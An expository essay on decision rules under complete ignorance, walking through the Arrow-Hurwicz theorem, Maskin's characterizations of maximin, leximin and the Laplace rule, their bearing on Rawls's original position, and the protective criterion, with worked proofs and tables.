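*Consistent choice* requires that an act that is optimal on a menu remain optimal when other acts are removed. It also requires that if two acts are optimal on a menu and more acts are added, either both remain optimal or neither does. *Symmetry* and *duplication* are the familiar axioms, applied to choices. *Weak dominance* requires that if an act is optimal, so is any available act that is at least as good in every state.

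Consistent choice implies both ordering and menu independence, a result that Maskin credits to Herzberger. Say that a ranks at least as high as b if a is optimal when only a and b are available. To show that this ranking is transitive, suppose a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. At least one of the three is optimal when all are available. If c is, it remains optimal when a is removed. Then b and c are both optimal on the smaller menu, so b must also be optimal among all three. By the same reasoning, if b is optimal among all three, so is a. So a is optimal among all three in every case. It remains optimal when b is removed, so a ranks at least as high as c.

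Minimax regret lacks this property, since adding the act r to Puppe and Schlag's example changes its choice from p to q.

### The proof

Start with two acts that have the same outcomes in opposite states.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 1 |

By symmetry, these acts tie, as in Milnor's proof.

Now split state 1 into two copies.

| Act | State 1a | State 1b | State 2 |
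|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 9 | 1 |

By duplication, a = (1, 1, 9) and b = (9, 9, 1) still tie. By symmetry, b also ties with (1, 9, 9), which has the same outcomes in a different order. So (1, 1, 9) ties with (1, 9, 9).

The last step is the same as Milnor's. The acts (1, 1, 9) and (1, 9, 9) tie, and by weak dominance any act (1, x, 9) with x between 1 and 9 ranks between them. It therefore ties with both, whether x is 1.01 or 8.99.

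The argument works for any number of states. To get ten states, for example, we split state 1 of the original table into nine copies. Then a has nine 1s and one 9, while b has nine 9s and one 1. Any other ten-state act with a worst outcome of 1 and a best of 9 lies between a and b once the outcomes of each act are sorted.

Improving an act's best or worst outcome never lowers its rank. For example, if one act's worst and best outcomes are 1 and 9 and another's are 2 and 12, then with three states the first act ties with (1, 1, 9) and the second with (2, 2, 12). Since (2, 2, 12) is better in every state, the second act ranks at least as high by weak dominance. By duplication, (1, 1, 9) and (2, 2, 12) compare in the same way as (1, 9) and (2, 12), so a single ranking of pairs of extremes covers problems with any number of states.

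Conversely, suppose a complete and transitive ranking of pairs of worst and best outcomes never places a pair lower when one of its extremes improves. Any such ranking gives a rule with all four properties, because relabelling or copying states doesn't change an act's extremes, and making some outcomes better can't make either extreme worse.

The proof doesn't add or average utilities. Maskin points out that the theorem therefore still holds when the chooser can only rank outcomes, unlike Milnor's derivations of maximin and the Hurwicz rule. The simplified proof in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* doesn't even assume that the chooser can compare every pair of acts. A chooser who can't decide how (1, 9) compares with (3, 4) must still treat (1, 4, 9) and (1, 2, 9) as equally good.

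### What the theorem allows and excludes

The four properties do not determine how to weigh a better best outcome against a better worst one. Five rules have all four properties but do not all rank (1, 9) and (3, 4) the same way.

| Rule | Score of (1, 9) | Score of (3, 4) | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 3 | (3, 4) |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | (3, 4) |
| √(worst × best) | 3 | 3.46 | (3, 4) |
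| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | (1, 9) |
| Maximax | 9 | 4 | (1, 9) |

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* describes the possibility that the weights depend on the extremes themselves. The square-root rule, which needs positive utilities, is an example. It gives the best outcome a weight of 1/(1 + √(best/worst)), which is 0.25 for (1, 9) and about 0.46 for (3, 4). The rule becomes more cautious as the ratio of best to worst increases.

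Stranger rules also qualify, such as one that ranks acts by their worst outcomes and breaks ties by their best. Another ranks all acts equally, which weak dominance allows because it never requires a strict preference. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* excludes that rule by adding strict dominance. Maskin shows that adding strict dominance and linearity narrows the class almost to the Hurwicz rules. For some fixed α, every act chosen then has the highest Hurwicz score, though the rule may still break ties among such acts unless continuity is also required.

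Each excluded rule violates at least one of the four properties, and dropping any one property would allow rules that depend on more than the best and worst outcomes.

| Property dropped | A rule that has the other three |
|---|---|
| Consistent choice | Minimax regret; the protective criterion |
| Symmetry | Expected utility with unequal probabilities |
| Duplication | Leximin; the Laplace rule |
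| Weak dominance | Ranking acts by the average of their *different* outcomes |

The rule in the last row averages an act's outcomes, counting each outcome once however many states it occurs in. It therefore gives weight to middle outcomes without counting states. But it scores (1, 1, 9) at 5 and (1, 4, 9) at 4.67, so it ranks the second act lower even though that act is at least as good in every state. Weak dominance is needed to exclude this rule.

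The proof stops applying to leximin and the Laplace rule when it splits state 1. Before the split, both rules rank (1, 9) and (9, 1) equally. After it, both rank (9, 9, 1) above (1, 1, 9), leximin because the second-worst outcome is 9 rather than 1, and the Laplace rule because the total is 19 rather than 11.

Splitting a state's probability between its copies preserves the tie between a and b but violates symmetry. If state 1 has a probability of ½, each copy gets ¼, so the three states have unequal probabilities. Reordering an act's outcomes can then change its expected utility. With probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½, (1, 1, 9) has an expected utility of 5, while (9, 1, 1) has an expected utility of 3. Equal probabilities conflict with duplication, so no assignment of probabilities satisfies both conditions.

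### What the result costs

In the table with f = (1, 4, 9), g = (1, 2, 9) and h = (9, 1, 3), every rule that the theorem allows ranks all three acts equally. The tie between f and h is defensible, since each is better than the other in some state, but the tie between f and g is much harder to accept because it violates strong dominance.

Arrow and Hurwicz's approach does give a reason to ignore how many states have good outcomes. Suppose one act gives 9 in 999 states and 1 in the other, while another act gives 1 in 999 states and 9 in the other. The first looks far better, but a completely ignorant chooser can reply that a different description could have divided the states the other way round. That reply doesn't apply to f and g. The chooser can prefer f without counting states or guessing how likely they are, because choosing f can improve the outcome and cannot make it worse.

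A reader commenting on *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* offers another defence, that without probabilities there is no principled way to weight the middle outcomes. But leximin ranks f above g without giving them numerical weights. The protective criterion does the same without counting states.

A more practical response is to apply a rule such as maximin and then discard any optimal act that another available act dominates, as f dominates g. With only g and h available, this two-step rule selects both. When f is also available, it selects f and h, so h is still optimal but g is not. This violates the second part of consistent choice.

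It is debatable whether that is a serious fault. The two-step rule still satisfies symmetry, duplication and weak dominance, and it never chooses a dominated act. It also satisfies a milder consistency requirement that Maskin lists, under which an act can stop being optimal only if one of the newly added acts is optimal. Here g stops being optimal when f is added, and f is optimal. The full version of consistent choice requires h to stop being optimal as well, although f is no better than h by the rule's standard. The alternative is to reject duplication, as Gustafsson does, but *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* concludes that the case for considering only the best and worst outcomes then fails too.

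### A definition of ignorance

In the introduction to the 1977 reprint, Arrow and Hurwicz offer "a possible characterization of the concept of complete ignorance" rather than advice to be careful. They want the properties to reflect the idea that the chooser has no prior information that singles out any state.

Arrow and Hurwicz contrast their approach with the axioms of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage, which imply that a rational chooser has subjective probabilities. Under those axioms, the only way to express complete ignorance is to give all states equal probability. Arrow and Hurwicz do not assume a fixed list of states, and they place their conclusions closer to Shackle's. The lack of a fixed list matters because of duplication, which requires the same choice under a coarse list of states as under a finer one that adds no relevant distinctions. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis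 later reached a similar result without using states.

Of Arrow and Hurwicz's axioms, only symmetry and duplication express ignorance. Someone who knows the probabilities can also satisfy consistent choice and weak dominance. It is hard to avoid mixing axioms about ignorance with axioms about rationality if the evidence for ignorance has to come from what people choose. In *The ignorant observer*, Gajdos and Kandil (2007) quote Michèle Cohen and Jean-Yves Jaffray's argument that the axioms must express both the chooser's ignorance and the chooser's rationality. Gajdos and Kandil prefer to treat information as part of the problem. They represent what the chooser knows as a set of possible probability distributions, and complete ignorance as the set of all distributions. This separates the chooser's information from their attitude to uncertainty.

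None of the four properties favours caution over optimism. If a rule has all four, so does the rule obtained by multiplying every utility by −1, applying the original rule and reversing its ranking. For example, if a is at least as good as b in every state, then −b is at least as good as −a in every state, so the original rule ranks −b at least as high as −a, and the reversed ranking puts a at least as high as b. This procedure turns maximin into maximax, so any argument for maximin that used only the four properties would work equally well for maximax. Milnor needed convexity to separate maximin from maximax.

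### Rawls and the original position

The theorem became relevant to political philosophy through John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. This *original position* can be treated as a decision under ignorance. Each act is a way of arranging society, each state is being a particular person, and each outcome is how well off that person would be. Rawls argues for a maximin principle, under which inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi had started from a similar position, but they assumed that a person was equally likely to have any place in society, and concluded that society should maximize average utility.

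Gajdos and Kandil report that Rawls (1974), in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave*, cited Arrow and Hurwicz's model as a step towards a formal derivation of his view. One of the reply's headings describes risk aversion as "a consequence, not as an assumption". The theorem helps Rawls against Harsanyi because it excludes the use of equal probabilities. But risk aversion does not follow from the theorem, which also allows maximax. Deriving maximin requires a further premise, such as convexity, and a critic can then ask what justifies that premise in the original position.

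Rawls did not always rest his case for maximin on decision theory. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertainty "two very different things", and said that his reasons for the standard were independent of the rule. If so, the failure to derive the rule from ignorance does not weaken those reasons.

Arrow did not think that his theorem supported maximin. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), a review of Rawls's book, he wrote that the axioms make choice depend on "some function of the maximum and the minimum utility". He objected to maximin because it lets any gain to the worst off, however small, outweigh any loss to others that doesn't push them down to the worst off's original level. His example is medical treatment that keeps some people barely alive, with little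 satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. Suppose three people have utilities of (1, 20, 20) without the treatment and (2, 3, 3) with it. Maximin selects the treatment, but a Hurwicz rule rejects it if α, the weight on the maximum, is above 1/18, and that rule also satisfies Arrow and Hurwicz's properties.

Gajdos and Kandil reach a similar verdict with a different model. They prove that, under their most restrictive conditions, an ignorant and impartial observer ranks societies by

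θ × (lowest utility) + (1 − θ) × (average utility),

where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the utility scales have the same range for everyone. Harsanyi's view corresponds to θ = 0 and Rawls's to θ = 1. Impartiality doesn't determine θ, so it can't settle their dispute. Gajdos and Kandil argue that Harsanyi assumes neutrality towards uncertainty and that Rawls assumes extreme aversion to it from the outset. They favour a value in between. With θ = ½, a society with utilities (1, 4, 9) scores 2.83 and one with (1, 2, 9) scores 2.5, so the middle person counts, as Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem does not allow.

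Using the theorem in the original position also raises a problem. If states are people's places in society, duplication makes the number of people in each place irrelevant. A society with one person at 1 and 999 at 9 ranks equally with a society that has 999 people at 1 and one at 9. Unlike the number of states, which may depend on how the problem is described, the number of people is a fact about the society. The theorem also excludes leximin, so reading Rawls's argument as support for a leximin version of his principle requires rejecting duplication. De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024) note in *Original position arguments* that Derek Parfit and Philippe Van Parijs read the argument this way.

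De Coninck and Van De Putte use a weaker axiom than duplication, which requires only that the choice stay the same when *every* state is copied the same number of times. They also keep people separate from states, so copying a state doesn't add anyone to society. If both states in the opening table are copied once, a becomes (1, 1, 9, 9) and b becomes (9, 9, 1, 1), and leximin and the Laplace rule still tie them. With this axiom, the proof no longer shows that (1, 1, 9) and (1, 9, 9) tie, so both rules are possible again.

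## Maskin's axioms for leximin

Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem assumes duplication, which excludes leximin. In 1979 Maskin showed which premises lead to leximin instead. If outcomes come in enough grades, only leximin and its optimistic counterpart, leximax, satisfy ordering, menu independence, symmetry, strong dominance, separability and ordinality. Adding weak pessimism excludes leximax, because leximax never ranks an act above one with a better best outcome.

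The same paper characterizes maximin without Milnor's convexity axiom and includes a theorem for the Laplace rule. The table shows the three lists side by side, with the same labels as the table of Milnor's rules.

| Axiom | Maximin | Leximin | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering and menu independence | used | used | used |
| Symmetry | used | used | used |
| Strict dominance | used | holds | holds |
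| Strong dominance | fails | used | used |
| Separability | fails | used | used |
| Duplication | used | fails | fails |
| Continuity | used | fails | used |
| Linearity | holds | holds | used |
| Ordinality | used | used | fails |
| Weak pessimism | used | used | holds |

### Separability against duplication and continuity

The axiom lists for maximin and leximin differ less than they appear to, because strict dominance and separability together imply strong dominance. Suppose f = (1, 4, 9) and g = (1, 2, 9), which differ only in state 2. Separability lets the chooser ignore states 1 and 3, which leaves a one-state problem where f gives 4 and g gives 2. Strict dominance then ranks f higher. The same reasoning applies whenever one act is at least as good as another in every state and better in some.

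Strict dominance can therefore replace strong dominance in the list for leximin. The two rules then share ordering, menu independence, symmetry, strict dominance, ordinality and weak pessimism. Adding separability to these axioms gives leximin, while adding duplication and continuity gives maximin.

Separability also explains why leximin compares the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equal. A rule that compares the worst outcomes, then the best, and only then the ones in between satisfies every other axiom on leximin's list, including strong dominance. It ranks (0, 1, 4) above (0, 2, 3), since the worst outcomes are equal and 4 is better than 3. But if the shared outcome in state 1 rises from 0 to 9, the worst outcomes become 1 and 2, and the ranking reverses. Separability rules this out, because it doesn't let the ranking of two acts depend on an outcome they share in some state.

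### States as persons

Maskin proves the leximin theorem by turning it into a theorem about social choice, with states as persons and acts as social alternatives, as in Rawls's original position. Symmetry becomes anonymity, the condition that it doesn't matter which person has which utility. Strong dominance becomes the strong Pareto principle, which ranks an alternative higher if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Separability becomes the condition that people who are indifferent between two alternatives don't affect their ranking. Ordinality becomes the condition that the ranking depends only on comparisons of people's utility levels, not of their gains or losses.

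d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, had already proved that leximin and leximax are the only rules for social choice that meet these conditions. Their proof is easier to follow when translated back into acts and states.

Suppose two acts differ in only two states, where one gives (2, 3) and the other gives (1, 4), a wider range of outcomes. However the chooser ranks these two acts, ordinality requires the same ranking for every pair of acts with the same order of outcomes. Separability requires that the ranking stay the same whatever outcomes the acts share in other states.

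The acts (2, 3) and (1, 4) can't tie. If they did, then by ordinality (1.5, 3) would also tie with (1, 4), since 1.5 still lies between 1 and 3. By transitivity (2, 3) would then tie with (1.5, 3), but (2, 3) ranks higher by strong dominance. So either the narrow act ranks higher in every such case, or the wide act does.

If the act with the narrower range of outcomes is preferred, a chain of comparisons extends the result to acts that differ in several states, such as (1, 9, 9) and (4, 4, 4).

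| Act | Total | Why it ranks above the act in the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9, 9) | 19 | |
| (2, 4, 9) | 15 | The narrow pair (2, 4) replaces the wide pair (1, 9) |
| (3, 4, 4) | 11 | The narrow pair (3, 4) replaces the wide pair (2, 9) |
| (4, 4, 4) | 12 | Strong dominance |

Each replacement raises the worst outcome by 1 and lowers another outcome by 5, but the chooser must still count it as an improvement. Adding more states with an outcome of 9 only makes the chain longer and its steps smaller. So an act with a better worst outcome ranks higher, however much worse its other outcomes are. If the worst outcomes are equal, the same argument applies to the second-worst outcomes, which gives leximin. If the chooser instead prefers the wide act, the mirror-image argument gives leximax.

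d’Aspremont and Gevers took this second half of the proof from the economist Peter Hammond. They point out that it uses neither ordinality nor separability. Those axioms are needed only to show that the narrow act must always win or always lose.

Weak pessimism requires only one cautious choice, but ordinality extends that choice to every pair of acts whose outcomes come in the same order, which leads to the theorem's extreme conclusion. For example, the acts (2, 3) and (1, 4) have the same total, so even a slightly cautious person would choose (2, 3). Ordinality then commits that person to choosing (1.01, 1.02) over (1, 1,000,000), because the four outcomes come in the same order.

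The proof for maximin uses the same step. Strict dominance and continuity imply Arrow and Hurwicz's weak dominance, so their theorem applies and only the best and worst outcomes matter. By weak pessimism, the chooser prefers an act with a lower best outcome in at least one case, say (3, 4) over (1, 9). Ordinality extends this preference to every pair of acts in which one act's best and worst outcomes both lie strictly between the other's. Dominance then implies that an act with a better worst outcome always ranks higher, and continuity implies that acts with equal worst outcomes tie. The proof thus uses ordinality and weak pessimism where Milnor's used convexity.

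### Why ignore what the acts share?

The translation preserves the logic of the axioms, but the reasons for them can change. The moral equality of persons justifies anonymity, while ignorance about states justifies symmetry. The reason for separability also changes.

d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, observe that separability makes it unnecessary to say exactly who belongs to a society, as long as everyone with a stake is included. The corresponding advantage for a decision under ignorance is considerable. The chooser doesn't need a complete list of states, only a list of the states in which the choice makes a difference.

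*Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism* (Sakamoto 2024) gives an example of what separability excludes. Suppose a four-person society gives the worst-off person's utility a weight of 0.7 and each other person's a weight of 0.1.

| First alternative | Second alternative | Scores | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20, 90, 100) | (8, 30, 90, 100) | 28 and 27.6 | First |
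| (10, 20, 1, 0) | (8, 30, 1, 0) | 3.1 and 3.9 | Second |

Only the third and fourth persons' utilities change between the rows, and those persons are indifferent between the alternatives in both rows. The first person is worst off in the top row but not in the bottom row, so a society that cares about relative position has a reason to treat the rows differently.

That reason is weaker for states. Four persons live in the same society, but only one of four states will occur. If state 3 occurs, both acts give 90 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, so the choice between them makes no difference, and if another state occurs, the chooser does not get the state 3 outcome. A defender of maximin can reply that the shared outcomes determine what an act guarantees. In the top row the first act guarantees 10 and the second 8. In the bottom row both guarantee 0, so the first act offers no better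 guarantee. Whether to accept separability therefore depends on whether a guarantee has value in itself, or only because of what happens in the state that occurs.

Sakamoto proposes a weaker axiom, rank separability, which ignores a shared outcome only if it has the same position in both sorted lists. Combined with linearity, strong Pareto and a mild preference for equality, it allows a large family of rules. Each rule divides the sorted lists into blocks, compares the weighted sums of the lowest block and moves up a block if they tie. If each block contains a single position, the rule is leximin.

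Another member of the family compares the worst outcomes first and then the total of the others. It ranks (1, 4, 9) above (1, 6, 6), while leximin does the reverse. Many people would probably find this rule more sensible than leximin, since it gives absolute priority to the worst outcome but not to the second-worst. But it violates full separability, because raising the shared outcome from 1 to 9 makes the worst outcomes 4 and 6, which reverses the ranking.

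### Leximin's failure of continuity

Compare the acts (1/n, 1) and (0, 5) as n grows.

| n | First act | Second act | Leximin ranks higher | Maximin ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 5) | First | First |
| 10 | (0.1, 1) | (0, 5) | First | First |
| 1,000 | (0.001, 1) | (0, 5) | First | First |
| Limit | (0, 1) | (0, 5) | Second | Tie |

Leximin reverses its ranking in the limit, but maximin only goes from a strict preference to a tie, which continuity allows.

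D'Aspremont and Gevers explain in their 2002 survey that one reason to want continuity is to limit the effect of small errors in measuring utility. But maximin's success in the table gives little such protection. If the first act's worst outcome is 0.001 and the chooser mistakenly puts it at −0.001, maximin switches to the second act, just as leximin does.

The mistake matters more by leximin's own standard than by maximin's. For a maximin chooser, the two acts differ by only a thousandth, and the gap between 1 and 5 is irrelevant. A leximin chooser cares about that gap, since it breaks the tie in the limit, but still lets a difference of a thousandth override it. Continuity is a reasonable objection to combining those two attitudes.

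Continuity has no effect if outcomes have only finitely many utility levels, because a sequence of utilities can then converge only by eventually equaling its limit. Leximin then satisfies continuity, and duplication is the only axiom on maximin's list that it violates.

This creates a difficulty for Maskin's theorem about maximin, which makes no assumption about the number of grades, a feature he counts as an advantage. The rule that ranks acts by their worst outcomes and breaks ties by their best satisfies ordering, menu independence, symmetry, strict dominance, duplication, ordinality and weak pessimism. With finitely many grades, it also satisfies continuity. Yet it ranks (0, 5) above (0, 1), while maximin ranks them equally. The theorem therefore holds only if outcomes vary finely enough for continuity to exclude this rule, as it does in the table above.

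### Enough grades of outcome

Maskin does state such an assumption for leximin, namely that there are infinitely many grades unless all outcomes are equally good. The chain from (1, 9, 9) to (4, 4, 4) shows why, since it needed outcomes of 2 and 3 between the worst outcomes of the two acts. A chooser who sorts outcomes only into bad, fair and good doesn't have such steps.

Maskin gives a counterexample with three grades. Label them 1, 2 and 3, where the numbers show only the order. In a problem with three states, there are ten possible acts once the outcomes of each are sorted. Leximin ranks them as follows, from highest to lowest:

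(3, 3, 3), (2, 3, 3), (2, 2, 3), (2, 2, 2), (1, 3, 3), (1, 2, 3), (1, 2, 2), (1, 1, 3), (1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 1)

Maskin's rule changes the leximin ranking only by swapping (2, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 3). The two acts are adjacent in that ranking, so the new one is still transitive. They have no outcome in common, so separability doesn't apply to them, and neither dominates the other however their outcomes are arranged. Ordinality doesn't rule out the swap, because with three grades no other pair of acts has the same pattern of outcomes. The rule is not leximax, since it still ranks (2, 2, 3) above (1, 3, 3).

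With more than three states, Maskin applies the same swap to acts that agree everywhere else. With four states, this produces a cycle, so the rule violates ordering. The swap ranks (1, 2, 3, 3) above (2, 2, 2, 2), because the acts share a 2 in one state and form the exceptional pair in the other three. Leximin ranks (2, 2, 2, 2) above (1, 3, 3, 3), which ranks above (1, 2, 3, 3) by strong dominance.

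A different rule repairs the counterexample. It assigns the three grades values of 0, 1 and 1.6 and ranks acts by the sum of these values across states. It also disagrees with leximin, because it ranks (1, 3, 3), with a sum of 3.2, above (2, 2, 2), with a sum of 3. It disagrees with leximax too, because it ranks (2, 2), with a sum of 2, above (1, 3), with a sum of 1.6. The rule satisfies all of Maskin's axioms for leximin with any number of states, so he was right that the theorem fails with three grades.

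To do without the assumption, Maskin adds a weakened form of duplication. Splitting a state must leave the ranking of two acts unchanged if no outcome of one is exactly as good as an outcome of the other. Leximin violates full duplication but satisfies this version, because two acts with no grade in common have different worst outcomes, and splitting a state doesn't change either one. The rule with values of 0, 1 and 1.6 violates the weakened form. Splitting the second state turns (2, 2) and (1, 3) into (2, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 3), and the ranking reverses.

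Weak duplication makes the intermediate steps unnecessary because it reduces every comparison to one with two states. Suppose a rule ranks (1, 6, 9) above (4, 5, 7).

1. Raise the 6 to 9 and lower the 5 to 4. By strong dominance, (1, 9, 9) ranks above (4, 4, 7).
2. Reorder the second act. By symmetry, (1, 9, 9) ranks above (7, 4, 4).
3. States 2 and 3 are now copies, and the acts have no grade in common. By weak duplication, (1, 9) ranks above (7, 4).

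A rule that favours the cautious act in two-state problems can't rank (1, 9) above (7, 4), so it can't rank (1, 6, 9) above (4, 5, 7) either. If two acts share some outcomes, symmetry and separability allow those outcomes to be removed first. With weak duplication included, the axioms lead to leximin or leximax however few grades there are, and weak pessimism again selects leximin.

Maskin's characterization of leximin is probably his best theorem for someone who takes ignorance seriously, since leximin satisfies duplication when the acts being compared have no outcomes in common. Requiring duplication for other acts as well would conflict with strong dominance.

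Infinitely many acts or states can also cause trouble. Maskin thought that his assumption of finite problems was convenient but unnecessary. Mosquera and colleagues disagree, arguing that Milnor's results extend to infinite problems more or less directly but Maskin's do not, partly because he requires a rule to select at least one act from every menu. For example, suppose a menu has an act for each whole number a that gives a/(a + 1) in every state. Each act is worse than the next, so none is optimal. Leximin is hard even to define with infinitely many states, because the sorted list of an act without a worst outcome has no first entry.

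### When differences in utility count

Maskin's theorem for the Laplace rule keeps ordering, menu independence, symmetry, strong dominance and separability. It replaces ordinality and weak pessimism with continuity, and assumes that utilities measure the differences between outcomes.

The theorem as printed lists only those six axioms, but they are not enough. For non-negative utilities, ranking acts by the sum of the square roots of their utilities satisfies all six. That rule ranks (4, 4) above (0, 9), with sums of 4 and 3, while the Laplace rule ranks (0, 9) higher. Maskin's proof also uses linearity, and his summary table includes it. The square-root rule violates linearity because adding 100 to every utility changes the sums to about 20.40 and 20.44, which reverses the ranking.

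Maskin's *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978) proves the same result for social choice and states the missing axiom. The proof uses a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu. If there are at least three states, a continuous and separable ranking compares sums of transformed utilities, where the function that transforms them may differ between states. Symmetry makes the function the same for every state, strong dominance makes it increasing, and linearity makes it a straight line.

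The last step can be explained without the function. By continuity, some sure amount, say 0.6, ties with the act (0, 1). By linearity, the corresponding point for any two outcomes is 60% of the way from the lower to the higher. By separability, two copies of that point can replace the two outcomes inside a longer act. The act (0, 0.6, 0.6, 1) can therefore be simplified in two ways.

- Replace 0 and 1 with two outcomes of 0.6. The result is a sure 0.6.
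- Replace 0 and 0.6 with two outcomes of 0.36, and replace 0.6 and 1 with two outcomes of 0.84. Then replace each pair of 0.36 and 0.84 with two outcomes of 0.648. The result is a sure 0.648.

So a sure 0.6 ties with a sure 0.648, which contradicts strict dominance. If the sure amount is t instead of 0.6, the second route leads to 3t² − 2t³, which equals t only when t is 0, ½ or 1. Strong dominance rules out 0 and 1, since (0, 1) is better than a sure 0 and worse than a sure 1. So t must be ½, which means any two outcomes can be replaced by their average. Repeated averaging brings every act as close as we like to a sure outcome equal to the act's average, and continuity then gives the Laplace rule.

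Without continuity, the values 0 and 1 are possible again. There need not be a sure amount that ties with (0, 1), but sure amounts above some threshold still rank higher than (0, 1), and those below the threshold rank lower. The calculation rules out every threshold except 0, ½ and 1.

A threshold of 0 means that any sure amount above 0 ranks above (0, 1), as under leximin. A threshold of 1 corresponds to leximax. A threshold of ½ gives *weak utilitarianism*, under which an act with a larger total always ranks higher, but ties between equal totals may be broken. For example, (4, 4, 4) and (1, 2, 9) both total 12, and leximin could be used to rank (4, 4, 4) higher.

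Gevers and Deschamps (1978), in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, first proved that these are the only possibilities. Stated for decisions, a rule for at least three states that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong dominance, separability and linearity must be leximin, leximax or weakly utilitarian. The original proof was long, but Sakamoto explains the result more simply using the three thresholds.

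The joint theorem shows that a chooser can know the size of every utility difference, satisfy the axioms and still use leximin. Linearity and separability rule out moderate caution, such as a threshold of 0.3, because they require the threshold to be either ½ or at one of the extremes.

Adding ordinality to the other axioms excludes weak utilitarianism and leaves leximin and leximax, whereas adding continuity instead excludes those two and leaves the Laplace rule. Maskin emphasizes continuity in his 1978 paper, where leximin and utilitarianism satisfy the same conditions, except that leximin violates continuity and utilitarianism violates an equity condition favouring the worse off.

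### The case for ordinality

In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers trace the disagreement between leximin and utilitarianism to the information each uses, since leximin compares levels of utility and utilitarianism compares gains and losses. They reject the argument that leximin is preferable because its information is easier to collect. They think that once an observer can compare persons at all, the difference in difficulty is illusory, and that it is natural to assume both kinds of comparison are possible.

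Their doubt also applies to decisions under ignorance, since a chooser without probabilities may still know how much outcomes differ. Suppose that one act saves 100 lives in state 1 and 1,000 in state 2, while another saves 101 in state 1 and 102 in state 2. The chooser knows that the second act saves one more life in state 1 and 898 fewer in state 2. Ordinality requires the chooser to ignore this comparison, even though it uses no lotteries and so avoids Maskin's worry about basing a theory without probabilities on preferences about probabilities.

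Ordinality is more convincing if the chooser can rank outcomes that are too different to measure on a single scale. Even then, the argument for leximin also needs weak duplication unless the ranking has many grades. A chooser who can say only whether an outcome is bad, fair or good has a strong reason to accept ordinality, but the three-grade counterexample applies to that ranking.

In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers weaken ordinality without losing leximin. Their axiom lets the ranking depend on the *order* of the differences between outcomes, but not on their exact sizes. For example, the gaps between 1, 2, 4 and 8.5 come in the same order of size as the gaps between 1, 2, 4 and 9.6, so the axiom requires the same ranking of (4, 4, 4) against (1, 2, 8.5) as against (1, 2, 9.6). Leximin satisfies this axiom, but the Laplace rule doesn't, because (4, 4, 4) totals 12, which is more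 than the 11.5 of (1, 2, 8.5) but less than the 12.6 of (1, 2, 9.6).

This helps a chooser who can say that one improvement is larger than another but not by how much. The help is limited because, if outcomes vary continuously and the chooser can order *all* the differences between them, that order determines the sizes of the differences up to a choice of unit. The weaker axiom doesn't use this information because it depends only on the outcomes of the two acts being compared.

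Sakamoto endorses Morreau and Weymark's point that axioms like ordinality require the ranking to stay the same when the utility scale changes, rather than describing which comparisons are possible. This requirement severely restricts the available rules. A chooser who can't measure utility differences has no way to violate ordinality deliberately, but if a chooser can measure them, accepting ordinality means deciding to treat them as irrelevant, which needs a separate justification.

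Even linearity can be too restrictive. Maskin mentions the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that misery may dominate below a particular level of utility. Suppose this level is 0. A cautious chooser might take (1, 2) over (−1, 10) to avoid falling below it. If every utility rises by 10, the acts become (11, 12) and (9, 20), and both are well above the level of misery. The chooser could reasonably switch to the second act, but linearity and ordinality both require sticking with the first, so someone who is cautious only about catastrophes has to reject both axioms.

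## Barberà and Jackson's comparison of maximin, leximin and the protective criterion

Barberà and Jackson's *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion* (1988) characterizes all three criteria. The axioms in Maskin's leximin theorem are incompatible with full duplication. The protective criterion satisfies both duplication and strong dominance, but its ties are not transitive.

The idea behind the rule came from voting theory. *Protective behaviour in games* (Fiestras-Janeiro, Borm and van Megen, 1996) credits Barberà and Bhaskar Dutta with introducing it in 1982 to describe voters who report their preferences to protect themselves from the worst result as far as possible. Barberà and Jackson turned it into a rule for ranking lists of numbers of any finite length, which can represent acts with any finite number of states. Their axioms include convexity and duplication. Gustafsson notes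 that they call duplication "independence of duplicate states".

### Comparing sets of states or counting them

The protective criterion sets aside the states in which two acts have equally good outcomes and compares their worst outcomes in the rest. Fortemps and Pirlot give an equivalent definition that makes the rule easier to compare with leximin. For each level of utility, every act has a set of states in which it does better than that level. At the lowest level where two acts' sets differ, the act whose set contains the other's ranks higher. If neither set contains the other, the acts tie.

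Leximin raises the level in the same way, but it compares the *number* of states and stops when the numbers differ.

| Utility level | f = (1, 4, 9) | g = (1, 2, 9) | h = (9, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | States 2 and 3 | States 2 and 3 | States 1 and 3 |
| Above 2 | States 2 and 3 | State 3 | States 1 and 3 |
| Above 3 | States 2 and 3 | State 3 | State 1 |

The sets for f and g first differ at level 2, where f's set contains g's, so the protective criterion ranks f above g. At level 1, h's set neither contains nor is contained in the set that f and g share, so h ties with both. Under leximin, every act has two states at level 1. At level 2, g has only one, so it ranks last. At level 3, f has two states and h has one, so leximin ranks f above h and h above g.

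This also shows why leximin refines the protective criterion. If two acts have the same sets of states below some level, and at that level one act's set strictly contains the other's, then that act's set also has more states. So leximin agrees with every strict ranking under the protective criterion. The protective criterion in turn refines maximin. Suppose that a's worst outcome is better than b's. At any level below b's worst outcome, both acts' sets contain every state. At the level of b's worst outcome, a's set still contains every state, but b's doesn't. So the protective criterion also ranks a above b.

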